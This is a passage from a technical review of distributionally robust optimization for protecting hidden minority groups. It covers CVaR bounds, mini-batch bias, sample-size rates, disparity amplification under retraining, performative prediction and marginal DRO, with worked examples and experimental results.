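where $N$ is the number of training examples. The weights depend on the model, but this formula can ignore that dependence because the weights are already at their maximum, where a small change in them makes no difference to first order.

Duchi and Namkoong used this method for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each training step needs the loss of every example, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with the others'. With a million recordings, each step would require a million loss computations.

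### Why a small batch underestimates the worst case

In ordinary training, developers compute each step from a small random batch to avoid processing the whole dataset. Errors in the batch's average loss cancel out over many batches, but its worst-case loss is too low on average.

In the earlier population, 80% of people have a loss of 0, 10% have a loss of 1 and 10% have a loss of 2, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 1.50. In a batch of five, the worst-off fifth is one person, so the batch's CVaR is the highest loss. This averages only 1.08, largely because 59% of such batches contain nobody with a loss of 2. The average CVaR rises to 1.22 for batches of 10 and 1.39 for batches of 50.

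Levy and colleagues trace the bias to the threshold. The population's CVaR uses the one value of $\eta$ that is best for everyone's losses together, whereas each batch uses the value that is best for that batch alone. Choosing a separate minimum for every batch can only lower the average result. They prove that if losses lie between 0 and $B$, the shortfall for CVaR with batches of size $n$ is at most a constant times

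$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}$$

The relevant number is therefore $\alpha n$, the number of worst-off examples in a typical batch. For the chi-square ball the bound also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. It shrinks faster, as $1/n$, if the developer replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. Distributions may then lie any distance from the data, but the objective subtracts an amount proportional to their divergence.

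The simplest remedy is to use a batch large enough to make the bias small. Levy and colleagues also analyse a correction called multilevel Monte Carlo. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient from, say, 10 examples, then draws a larger batch of random size and measures the difference between its gradient and the average of the gradients from its two halves. Larger batches are drawn less often, so their corrections get proportionally more weight. If the largest possible batch has 5,120 examples, the corrected gradient has the same expected value as the gradient from 5,120 examples, but a step uses only 100 on average.

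With this correction, the number of gradient computations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible CVaR grows as $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. Simple batches achieve the same rate under extra conditions. The upper bound grows as $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ for adjusting the model and threshold together, and as $N/\epsilon^2$ for full-batch training. Levy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that samples random examples from the population can improve on $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ in the worst case. ERM needs $1/\epsilon^2$, so protecting groups as small as 1% of the population can require about 100 times as much computation. For the chi-square ball with a fixed radius, they left a gap between the best algorithm's rate of $1/\epsilon^3$ and the lower bound of $1/\epsilon^2$.

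Simple batches worked best in experiments by Levy and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks. They used two datasets, a mixture of handwritten and typewritten digits and the 1,000 image classes of ImageNet. To come within 2% of the optimal worst-case loss, full-batch training needed 9 to 16 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 examples on the digits, and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet. With the chi-square penalty, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes on ImageNet and full-batch training took 380. Batches of 10 took 850 minutes on ImageNet because of the overhead of so many steps, and never came within 2% on the digits. The multilevel method didn't come within 2% on either dataset because its rare, heavily weighted corrections made the steps too noisy.

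Levy and colleagues found that batches of more than 10 were usually enough to make the effect of the bias negligible, which they had not expected from the theory. The batch estimates were too low by about the predicted amount, but the model that minimised the biased objective was nearly the same as the one that minimised the true objective. A developer can therefore train on small batches but should not use them to report how badly the worst-off fare.

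### Later algorithms

Another line of work treats training as a game between one player who picks the model and another who picks the weights. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) also use the weights as sampling probabilities. Their algorithm draws a group according to its current weight, updates the model on one example from that group, and raises the group's weight if the loss was high. With $m$ known groups and $T$ examples drawn, the error shrinks as $\sqrt{m/T}$, and Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. If each data point is its own group and the weights are capped, the same algorithm minimises CVaR.

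Asness and colleagues also use the weights for sampling, to avoid drawing examples that have no effect. The ideal weights would be zero for everyone outside the worst-off fraction, but an algorithm that used them could not correct a wrong choice of people, because it would never sample anyone else again. Their method therefore keeps every weight strictly between zero and the cap while gradually shifting sampling towards the worst-off fraction. They prove that it converges for convex losses and report that it clearly outperforms other stochastic methods. They test it on investment portfolios, support-vector classifiers and structural design, but not on fairness problems.

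Some of the precision in the older methods is unnecessary. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) compares an exact threshold, found by bisection in every batch, with the corresponding percentile of the batch's losses. The two gave nearly identical CVaR on all three problems, and the percentile was generally faster to compute.

Guarantees are weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters. *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that the plain two-player method, in which both sides take simple gradient steps, need not converge to an optimum in that case. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2025) offers methods for a broad class of non-convex problems, but its simpler algorithm scales worse with batch size than its more complicated one. The results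 of Levy and colleagues on the bias and noise of batches do not require convexity, so their method can be used with neural networks, but without a guarantee of finding the best model.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

Even a perfect algorithm finds only the best model for the training sample, and the worst case in the sample may differ from the worst case in the population. Duchi and Namkoong work out how large the resulting error can be for the Cressie–Read family, in which a lower $k$ allows more extreme weights. Let $\hat\theta_n$ be the model that minimises the robust risk on $n$ examples. If losses are bounded, then with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors,

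$$R_k(\hat\theta_n; \rho) - \min_\theta R_k(\theta; \rho) \;\lesssim\; n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

For the chi-square ball ($k = 2$) and any higher $k$, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it usually does in ERM. When $k$ is below 2, it shrinks more slowly. To cut the error to a tenth of its size, a developer needs 100 times as many examples with $k = 2$, 1,000 times as many with $k = 3/2$, and 100,000 times as many with $k = 5/4$.

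More data are necessary because losses too rare to show up in the sample can have a large effect on the worst case. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.001. With uncertainty sets that cover every group making up at least a fifth of the population, CVaR is 0.005, the chi-square bound is 0.064 and the bound for $k = 3/2$ is 0.126. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with a loss of 1. Such a sample looks exactly like one from a population in which everyone has a loss of 0 and all these bounds are zero, so any estimate of a bound from it must be wrong for one of the two populations by at least half the difference between their true values.

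The same reasoning gives the rate. A loss that affects one person in $n$ will often be missing from a sample of $n$, and its effect on the bound is roughly proportional to $n^{-1/k_*}$. When $k_*$ is below 2, the ordinary sampling error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is larger and sets the rate instead. Duchi and Namkoong make the argument rigorous using losses with only two values, one of them rare, and prove that no procedure can improve on their rate by more than logarithmic factors. They then extend the result from estimating the worst case to choosing a model. How the error depends on the number of parameters remains open.

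CVaR avoids the slower rates but still needs more data as $\alpha$ shrinks. Levy and colleagues' bias bound also applies to the whole training sample, because that sample is one batch from the population. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is the same as with 100 examples and $\alpha = 1$. Worst-case losses computed from a sample are also too low on average, even if the model was not trained on that sample, so a developer who publishes one as an upper limit on group risk needs to add a margin.

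These rates describe the hardest populations for a given sample size. If the population is fixed, a growing sample eventually includes many examples of every loss that matters. Duchi and Namkoong show that the estimated parameters then approach their best values at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, provided the problem is smooth enough and has a unique solution. The errors are normally distributed, which allows confidence intervals. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on choosing actions such as treatments from past records, obtains even faster rates when the best action is usually clear. The result covers the Kullback–Leibler ball and small chi-square balls. The approach fails for CVaR, and whether a fast rate is possible there is unknown.

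### Choosing the set without group labels

A developer still has to choose $\alpha$, or a radius and $k$. One common choice of radius gives hidden groups almost no protection. Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, let the radius shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to improve the average loss on new data. The robust risk is then close to the average loss plus a small multiple of its standard deviation, which discourages models that did well on the sample by luck. With 10,000 examples and a radius of $5/n$ in their units, the variance of the weights is at most 0.001, so the ball is certain to cover only groups that make up at least 99.9% of the population. Protecting small groups requires a radius that stays fixed as the data grow.

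Duchi and Namkoong propose two ways to pick a fixed radius and $k$. In the first, the developer sorts the training data by outcome, cuts them into five equal groups and holds out a fifth of each group. The developer then trains a model for each candidate setting on the remaining data and picks the setting whose model has the lowest loss on its worst held-out set. The second method needs a small extra sample from a group known to be worse off than average, and the developer picks the setting with the lowest loss on that sample.

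Both ways of tuning worked in simulations. In one, a tenth of the 1,000 training examples followed a different rule from the rest, and tuning by outcome value improved predictions for that minority with little loss in average performance. In another, the population contained a continuous range of groups, each following its own blend of two rules. Tuning on 100 examples from the group halfway along the range also gave good predictions for the group at the rare end, which was absent from the training data. Tuning by outcome value was somewhat too cautious in this simulation.

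Neither method guarantees performance for the real groups. As Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge, the formal protection covers only reweightings inside whichever ball the developer ends up with. Sorting by outcome is informative only if the hidden groups differ in their outcomes or in how their errors vary with those outcomes. In speech recognition, the outcome is the transcript, and people with different accents may say much the same things, so each of the five sets could contain the same mix of accents. An extra sample reveals more, but someone must first identify a badly served group and collect data from it, which requires some of the knowledge that the method was meant to do without.

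Duchi and Namkoong call the lack of guidance on choosing $\alpha$ the most important limitation of their approach. A developer can start from a principle, such as protecting every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, and set $\alpha$ to match. The developer must still decide whether the loss in average performance is acceptable.

### Early evidence from digits, crime rates and dogs

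Duchi and Namkoong's main test with real data used 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with between 0% and 10% replaced by typewritten ones. They trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network, with no information about which images were typewritten. The table gives the classifier's error on new typewritten digits, in per cent, for ERM and for the chi-square ball with the largest radius they report.

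| Typewritten share in training | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

DRO reduced the overall error on typewritten digits at every share, with larger gains on some of the hard digits. It raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and that error stayed below 1%. The radius corresponds to a variance of 100, which covers groups of just under 1% and above. The guarantee therefore did not cover typewritten digits at a share of 0.1%, but DRO still helped them because they were among the examples with high losses. When training included no typewritten digits, DRO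 had none to give more weight to, and the results were mixed, with the error on the digit 9 falling by about 4 points and the error on the digit 6 rising by nearly 3.

How much DRO could raise the total number of mistakes depends on the share of typewritten digits. Among 60,000 digits with a typewritten share of 0.1%, DRO would make about one fewer mistake on the 60 typewritten digits and as many as 60 to 120 more on the handwritten ones. At a share of 10%, it would make about 90 fewer mistakes on typewritten digits and at most 54 to 108 more on handwritten ones, so the totals would be similar. Someone who wants to limit the worst group's risk may accept either exchange, but at the lower share DRO could add many mistakes for each one it prevents. Extra data from the minority also helped more than robust training did. Raising the typewritten share from 0.1% to 1% halved ERM's error, from 12.14%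 to 6.01%, whereas DRO at the lower share only reduced it to 10.4%.

Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 typewritten digits added to the handwritten ones. Loss on the worst subgroup was 17.5% to 27% lower than under ERM, with little or no harm to the average, but the gain in accuracy was minor. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by roughly 4 points while average accuracy fell by about 1 point. They had tuned the robust objective to do well on the hardest subpopulation, so the method achieved these results with some knowledge of the groups.

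Duchi and Namkoong also predicted violent crime rates in about 2,100 American communities from 122 characteristics. Over 50 random divisions of the data, DRO had much smaller errors than standard regularised regression for the communities that were hardest to predict, but its median error was similar or slightly higher. The experiment measured the largest errors directly and did not check whether the communities where they occurred had anything in common.

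Duchi and Namkoong's last experiment classified photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images of each. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy on each model's hardest breed was 0.17 with DRO and 0.03 with ERM. But overall accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 0.38 compared with 0.28, even though ERM is designed to do well on average. They suspect that DRO was partly acting as a regulariser, keeping the classifiers from overfitting the small training set, and say this makes the result hard to interpret. On the breeds where ERM was least accurate, DRO's accuracy improved up to a radius of 10 in their units and then declined, perhaps because the larger sets were too conservative.

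## How retraining can drive a minority away, and how worst-case training responds

The guarantees so far assume a fixed population. But a service that retrains on its users' data influences who those users are, because people who get poor results may leave and stop supplying data. A badly served group shrinks, the next model fits it even less well, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

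### Who stays, who leaves and who arrives

Their retention model runs in rounds. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $\theta^{(t)}$ the model they use. In the next round the number is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Here $b_k$ is the constant number of newcomers per round. The retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of a group's users who stay, and it falls as the group's risk rises. Each round, the developer trains a new model on data from the current users.

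Differences in error can produce much larger differences in group size, even before any retraining. If a group's risk stays constant, its size settles at $b_k/(1-\nu(R_k))$, which is the number of newcomers per round times the average number of rounds each person stays. Suppose the fraction of users who leave each round equals their word error rate. Recogniser A from the first section, with error rates of 4% and 30%, would keep a majority user for 25 rounds on average and a minority user for 3.3. A minority that makes up 10% of newcomers would then make up only 1.5% of users. With recogniser B, whose error rates are 6% and 14%, the minority would make up 4.5%.

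### When a fair solution is unstable

The number of users in each group is at a fixed point when the developer trains a model on the current users, some of them leave, and newcomers exactly replace them. The simplest fair fixed point has groups of equal size with equal risk. It is stable if small deviations from it die out and unstable if they grow. Each round's data are a random sample, so small deviations always occur, and a service at an unstable fixed point will eventually drift away from it.

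For $K$ groups of equal size with the same risk $R$, and a strongly convex loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unstable under ERM if

$$\rho_{\max}\big(G H^{-1} G^\top\big) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}$$

The left side measures how much the groups' risks change when the mix of training data shifts slightly and the developer refits the model. $G$ contains the gradient of each group's risk, $H$ contains the second derivatives of the overall risk, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The right side is large when newcomers make up most of each round's users, or when retention depends only weakly on risk.

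If the two groups in the earlier toy problem, with the values −1 and +1 and squared loss, have equal numbers of newcomers, the ERM estimate is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. The gradients at 0 are 2 and −2 and the second derivative is 2, so the sensitivity is $(2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$. If $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$, 37% of users stay each round, and the threshold is $2(e-1) \approx 3.4$. The sensitivity exceeds this threshold, so the fair solution is unstable.

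Suppose one group is 1% above its usual size and the other 1% below. ERM moves its guess 0.01 towards the larger group. The losses become about 0.98 and 1.02, so retention rises by 2% in the larger group and falls by 2% in the smaller one. Among the users who stay, the larger group is 3% above its usual size. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers and dilute the imbalance to $3/e$, or 1.10%. The imbalance therefore grows by about 10% a round and takes roughly 23 rounds to increase tenfold. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the only other fixed points are guesses of −1 and +1. At either point, the favoured group has no loss and keeps all its members, while the other group has a loss of 4 and loses 98% of its members every round.

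Less loyal users can make the service more stable. If users were twice as sensitive to loss, with $\nu(x) = e^{-2x}$, only 14% would stay at the fair solution. The threshold would be 6.4 and imbalances would die out, because most of the training data would come from newcomers. With the absolute distance as the loss, no retention function can make the fair solution stable, because ERM returns the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

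### Keeping every group above the minimum share

Worst-case training can stop a group's loss from depending on its size. In the example with squared loss, minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ gives a guess of 0 whatever the imbalance, as long as each group makes up at least a tenth of users. With $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$, both groups then keep 37% of their users, and the imbalance shrinks to 37% of its previous size each round as newcomers arrive. The mix of users approaches the mix of newcomers, so a group that supplies a tenth of newcomers ends up as a tenth of users.

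Hashimoto and colleagues also give a condition that does not require a fair fixed point to exist. Let $\beta_k$ be group $k$'s share of newcomers and $\nu_{\max}$ an upper limit on any group's retention. Suppose that the service starts with one round of newcomers, and that the group makes up more than $\alpha$ of both current users and newcomers. Its share will still be above $\alpha$ in the next round if

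$$\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) \ge 1 - (1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{\beta_k}{\alpha}$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be 10% and $\nu_{\max}$ be 90%. A group that supplies 20% of newcomers needs a retention rate of at least 80%. A group that supplies 15% needs at least 85%, and one that supplies just over 10% needs nearly 90%, the maximum.

With the DRO bound, this condition can be applied without group labels. Keeping the robust risk low enough in one round keeps every group's share above $\alpha$, so the same uncertainty set (for Hashimoto and colleagues, the chi-square ball with the larger radius) still covers every group in the next round, and the argument repeats for each later round.

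Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. A developer does not know the retention function or the groups' shares of newcomers. On a difficult task, even the lowest achievable robust risk may be too high. The assumption of a constant supply of newcomers is also weak. If members of a badly served group warn their friends, fewer people from that group will sign up, and keeping existing users satisfied may not be enough to maintain the group's share.

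### A simulated classifier and a typing test

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. Each round brought 1,000 newcomers from each of two groups, and users left in proportion to their group's classification error. One straight boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group was right only half the time for the other. ERM was fair at first, but on most runs chance differences in group size built up until the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 that group had almost disappeared. DRO with $\alpha = 0.2$ kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority was 1% of the population, far below the share that $\alpha$ was meant to protect, its accuracy under DRO was 75%.

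Their second test used a system that suggests the next word while someone types. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They used five training mixes, with between 10% and 90% African-American English, and trained one ERM and one DRO model on each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one model's suggestions. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The test produced 1,000 responses.

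Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the rounds using curves fitted to the survey answers, because they judged a live experiment that followed real users over time too expensive. In this simulation, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight declines for Standard American English. If those retention rates held, the number of minority users would level off twice as high, since each would stay for 6.7 rounds on average instead of 3.3.

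The answers are also an imperfect guide to how the dialect's speakers would behave. The researchers did not recruit workers by dialect before assigning them tweets, and saying yes in a survey is easier than continuing to use a product. Under DRO, workers who retyped African-American English were more satisfied than those who retyped Standard American English, apparently because they valued completed slang more than completed common words. The training loss therefore did not fully match what users cared about, although the theory assumes that this loss determines who leaves.

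Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups known to suffer from historical bias, so lowering the worst loss may do little for those groups. They also do not resolve how to protect hidden groups when the data contain outliers.

### Why people leave and where they go

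*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on actual departures from a music service. It analyses about 410 million interactions between listeners and recommended items, and counts listeners as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mainly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular ones. This pattern fits disparity amplification, but niche listeners might also leave for reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

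The long-run path again comes from a simulation. Shashidhar and colleagues prove that, in their model, niche users can disappear once the majority's share passes a threshold, and the same thing happened in a simulation fitted to the music data. The threshold can also move. In one artificial example with two equal groups, both became more active at first, but then the niche group declined until it disappeared. A developer who checked only the early rounds would have seen nothing wrong. As a remedy, Shashidhar and colleagues propose equalising error rates between the two kinds of listener, which requires sorting users by taste but not by demographic group.

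Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied similar dynamics with known groups. They show that common fairness criteria, such as equal approval rates, can still let a group dwindle if they do not equalise whatever makes people leave. Users of speaker verification may leave because of errors, whereas loan applicants may leave because of rejections. Worst-case training on prediction error would therefore help retain the speaker verification users, but not necessarily the loan applicants.

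Departure may also be good for those who leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several services that each retrain on their own users. In every stable outcome that attracts nearby states, each group uses a single service, and repeated average-loss training gives better results than it does with one provider. In the example with values of −1 and +1, two services could serve one group each with no loss, while a single fair service gives everyone a loss of 1. This benefit depends on having another service to join. With fewer services than groups, some groups must share, and a small one may again have little weight in the average loss.

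### Models that change their own data

Since 2020, researchers have studied such feedback under the name performative prediction, in which the distribution of data depends on the deployed model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists the work of Hashimoto and colleagues among the early special cases, along with studies of applicants who change their details to get a better credit score. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk when each is evaluated on the data that would result from its own deployment.

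A stable model can still be unfair. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared repeated ERM with repeated DRO on synthetic data drawn 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Both methods reached stable models. In the setting with the weakest feedback, DRO raised the minority's accuracy from 54% to 67% but lowered the majority's from 89% to 69%, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. Among 1,000 people, that is about 26 fewer mistakes for the minority and 165 more for the majority. Peet-Pare and colleagues also prove that repeated DRO converges if the robust objective is smooth and the worst-case distribution changes only slightly when the model does. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) calls these assumptions unrealistic.

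Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example in which repeated DRO swings between two models forever when it computes each round's worst-case weights from the previous model. Solving each round's problem exactly gives the fair model immediately, so the example counts against this shortcut rather than DRO itself. Repeated DRO still has no general guarantee of convergence. Their alternative, which needs no group labels, adds a multiple of the average squared loss to the average loss. They prove that it converges if the data react weakly enough to the model, but the larger the multiple, the weaker the reaction must be. The method narrowed gaps between groups on credit data and handwritten digits, with simulated feedback in both cases.

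Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, aim for the optimal model instead of a stable one. The developer starts with an estimate, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, of the data that would follow from deploying each model $\theta$. The method then minimises the highest risk over all responses close to that estimate:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

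$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A radius of $\log(1/\alpha)$ is enough to cover a hidden group's response to the model if the group always makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, because its density ratio then never exceeds $1/\alpha$. On synthetic data, stronger protection narrowed the gap between majority and minority but raised the average risk. Xue and Sun still used some group labels in this test: they chose the strength with a small labelled sample, aiming to keep the minority's risk at most 25% above the majority's. Their method also requires a reasonable estimate of how people react, which Hashimoto and colleagues' method does not.

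A more recent version replaces reweighting with small changes to the data points. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* that repeating this form of worst-case training converges to a stable model under standard conditions, and they test it in a simulation of credit scoring. They aim to protect against small samples and strategic applicants, and give no guarantee for hidden groups.

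Language models raise a related concern because text they generate can end up in later training data. *Position* (2026) argues that repeated training on such text removes rare examples first, which would harm speakers of dialects and of languages with little written material. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that a model's traits usually stayed the same or faded when successive models trained on generated text. Where a trait did grow, the text tended to degenerate into repetitive fragments. These findings ease the concern that biases will grow with each round of training, but they do not rule out the loss of rare dialects. The same study warns that a trait can easily grow if a provider keeps updating a model on user feedback that rewards that trait. Such feedback would not include the views of badly served users who had already left.

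## Separating hard groups from noisy outcomes

The bounds so far treat any large enough set of data points as a possible group, even if the people in it have nothing in common except bad luck. Suppose that a model predicts whether borrowers will repay, and that it has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of them, whatever their files contain. Every group that a lender could describe from the files then has the same expected error rate. But a fifth of borrowers will still get a wrong prediction, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is the average loss among those borrowers, which is 1.00. Training to minimise this bound therefore focuses on errors that may have been unavoidable.

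Duchi and colleagues call this approach joint DRO, because it can reweight individual pairs of input $X$ and outcome $Y$. Their alternative, marginal DRO, reweights only the inputs and keeps the distribution of outcomes for each input fixed.

### Averaging over outcomes first

Marginal DRO starts from the conditional risk, the expected loss for people with a given input:

$$\mu_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; (X, Y)) \mid X = x]$$

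It then takes the CVaR of this quantity instead of the CVaR of the individual losses:

$$R_{\text{marg}}(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_\theta(X) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

In the lending example, the conditional risk is 0.20 for everyone, so the marginal bound is also 0.20. The marginal bound never exceeds the joint bound, because averaging the losses before discarding those below the threshold cannot raise the result. The two bounds are equal when the input completely determines the outcome.

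The lower bound assumes that people with the same recorded input face the same distribution of outcomes, whichever group they belong to. Duchi and colleagues consider this reasonable when a human annotator produces the outcome by looking at the input. Speech recognition fits fairly well, since the transcriber hears the same recording as the model, including the speaker's accent. The assumption is much less plausible for loans or reoffending, where unrecorded circumstances affect the outcome and may differ between groups.

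A developer can also restrict the reweighting to some of the input variables. For example, someone who wants an image classifier to work equally well everywhere could reweight only locations and treat everything else about the picture as part of the random outcome. The bound then falls further, but it covers only groups that differ in location.

### A noisy majority and a quiet minority

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts $\theta x$ from a single input $x$, with absolute error as the loss. The minority, 15% of the points, has inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0, and its outcomes are exactly $|x|$. The majority has inputs between 0 and 1, and its outcomes are $x$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

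A slope of 1 is ideal for the right-hand group. Its loss is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, all of it due to noise. The left-hand group has an average loss of 1, because its predictions have the wrong sign.

At this slope, the worst-off 15% of observations are those with errors above 1.5. Three-quarters of them are points on the right where the noise happened to be large. The average loss across the whole 15% is 1.89, nearly twice the minority's actual risk. Marginal DRO instead compares expected errors, which are 0.80 at every point on the right and $2|x|$ on the left. Points with $x < -0.4$ then make up 60% of the worst-off fraction, and the bound falls to 1.16.

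Duchi and colleagues give 1 as the ERM slope and place the best slope for both groups near 0. The distribution they state leads to less extreme answers. ERM moves some way towards the minority, because a small change in slope barely affects the noisy majority, and the two groups' average losses are equal at a slope of about 0.63. These are the solutions for that distribution, with $\alpha = 0.15$:

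| Solution | Slope | Loss, left group | Loss, right group | Marginal CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the right group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| ERM | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Joint DRO | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Marginal DRO | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Joint DRO leaves the minority slightly worse off than ordinary training does, because the noise causes it to put more weight on the majority. Marginal DRO lowers the minority's average loss from 0.83 to 0.69. However, the majority's average loss rises to 0.85, so the worse-off group now has a slightly higher loss than before. This happens because marginal DRO also protects other sets of inputs, such as the points farthest to the right.

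### Estimating an expected loss from single outcomes

Developers observe losses, not conditional risks. If they can collect several outcomes for the same input, they can average them. Crowdsourced labels allow this, because several people can annotate the same item. With $n$ inputs, $m$ outcomes for each and losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated bound for a given model is, with high probability, at most a constant times

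$$\frac{M}{\alpha \sqrt{\min\{m, n\}}}$$

By this formula, ten labels for each of a million recordings give no better guarantee than ten labels for each of ten recordings. With only one label per input, the estimate equals joint DRO's.

Usually each input belongs to one person and has one outcome. To get round this, Duchi and colleagues rewrite the expected excess as a search over selection rules $h$, which assign each input a weight between 0 and 1:

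$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_\theta(X) - \eta)_+\big] = \sup_{h} \; \mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,(\ell(\theta; (X,Y)) - \eta)\big]$$

The conditional risk no longer appears on the right. Noise averages out because $h$ can depend only on the input. In a finite sample, though, every person may have a unique input, and an unrestricted $h$ could then give high weight to people whose losses are high only by chance. Restricting $h$ to smooth functions, which must give similar weights to similar inputs, works as a remedy if the conditional risk is also smooth.

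Duchi and colleagues tried three families of smooth rules. Two of them underestimate the worst case because they cannot reproduce the exact rule's jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The third replaces the average excess with its root mean square, as the chi-square ball does, and so estimates an upper bound. Only this family still gave reasonable models after training with $\alpha = 0.15$ and testing on the worst-off 5%. It is more cautious than necessary, because their formula multiplies the root mean square by $1/\alpha$ when $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$ would be enough. In the limit of unlimited data, setting $\alpha = 0.3$ therefore protects input-defined groups as small as 9%.

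### Moving loss between neighbours

The dual of this third version shows how it distinguishes bad luck from a badly served group. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of example $i$. The estimate of the root-mean-square excess is

$$\min_{B_{ij} \ge 0} \left\{ \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \Big( \ell_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} (B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta \Big)_+^2 \right)^{1/2} + \frac{\lambda}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \|X_i - X_j\|\, B_{ij} \right\}$$

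Duchi and colleagues interpret $B_{ij}$ as the amount of loss transferred from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty proportional to the distance between their inputs. Since the formula squares the excesses, spreading a large loss over several examples lowers the first term. An isolated error has neighbours with low losses, so it can be spread among them with little penalty and its contribution almost disappears. If nearby examples also have high losses, the loss would have to be moved to distant ones at a large penalty, so most of it stays where it is.

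For example, if two people have identical inputs and losses of 2 and 0, loss can be transferred between them without penalty. Both losses become 1, the average that repeated outcomes would have given. The transfer penalty $\lambda$ reflects how quickly the conditional risk can change with the input. When $\lambda$ is zero, all losses spread out evenly and the method becomes ERM. When $\lambda$ is very high, no loss is transferred and the result is joint DRO.

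The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input variables, $d$, grows. The error shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, so with nine variables, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples. Duchi and colleagues prove a faster rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for underestimates. The estimate is unlikely to fall far below the true worst case, though it may lie far above it. Halving this one-sided error takes 16 times as many examples, whatever the number of variables. A developer who wants an upper bound on group risk cares most about underestimates, so this result is more useful, provided the assumed smoothness is right.

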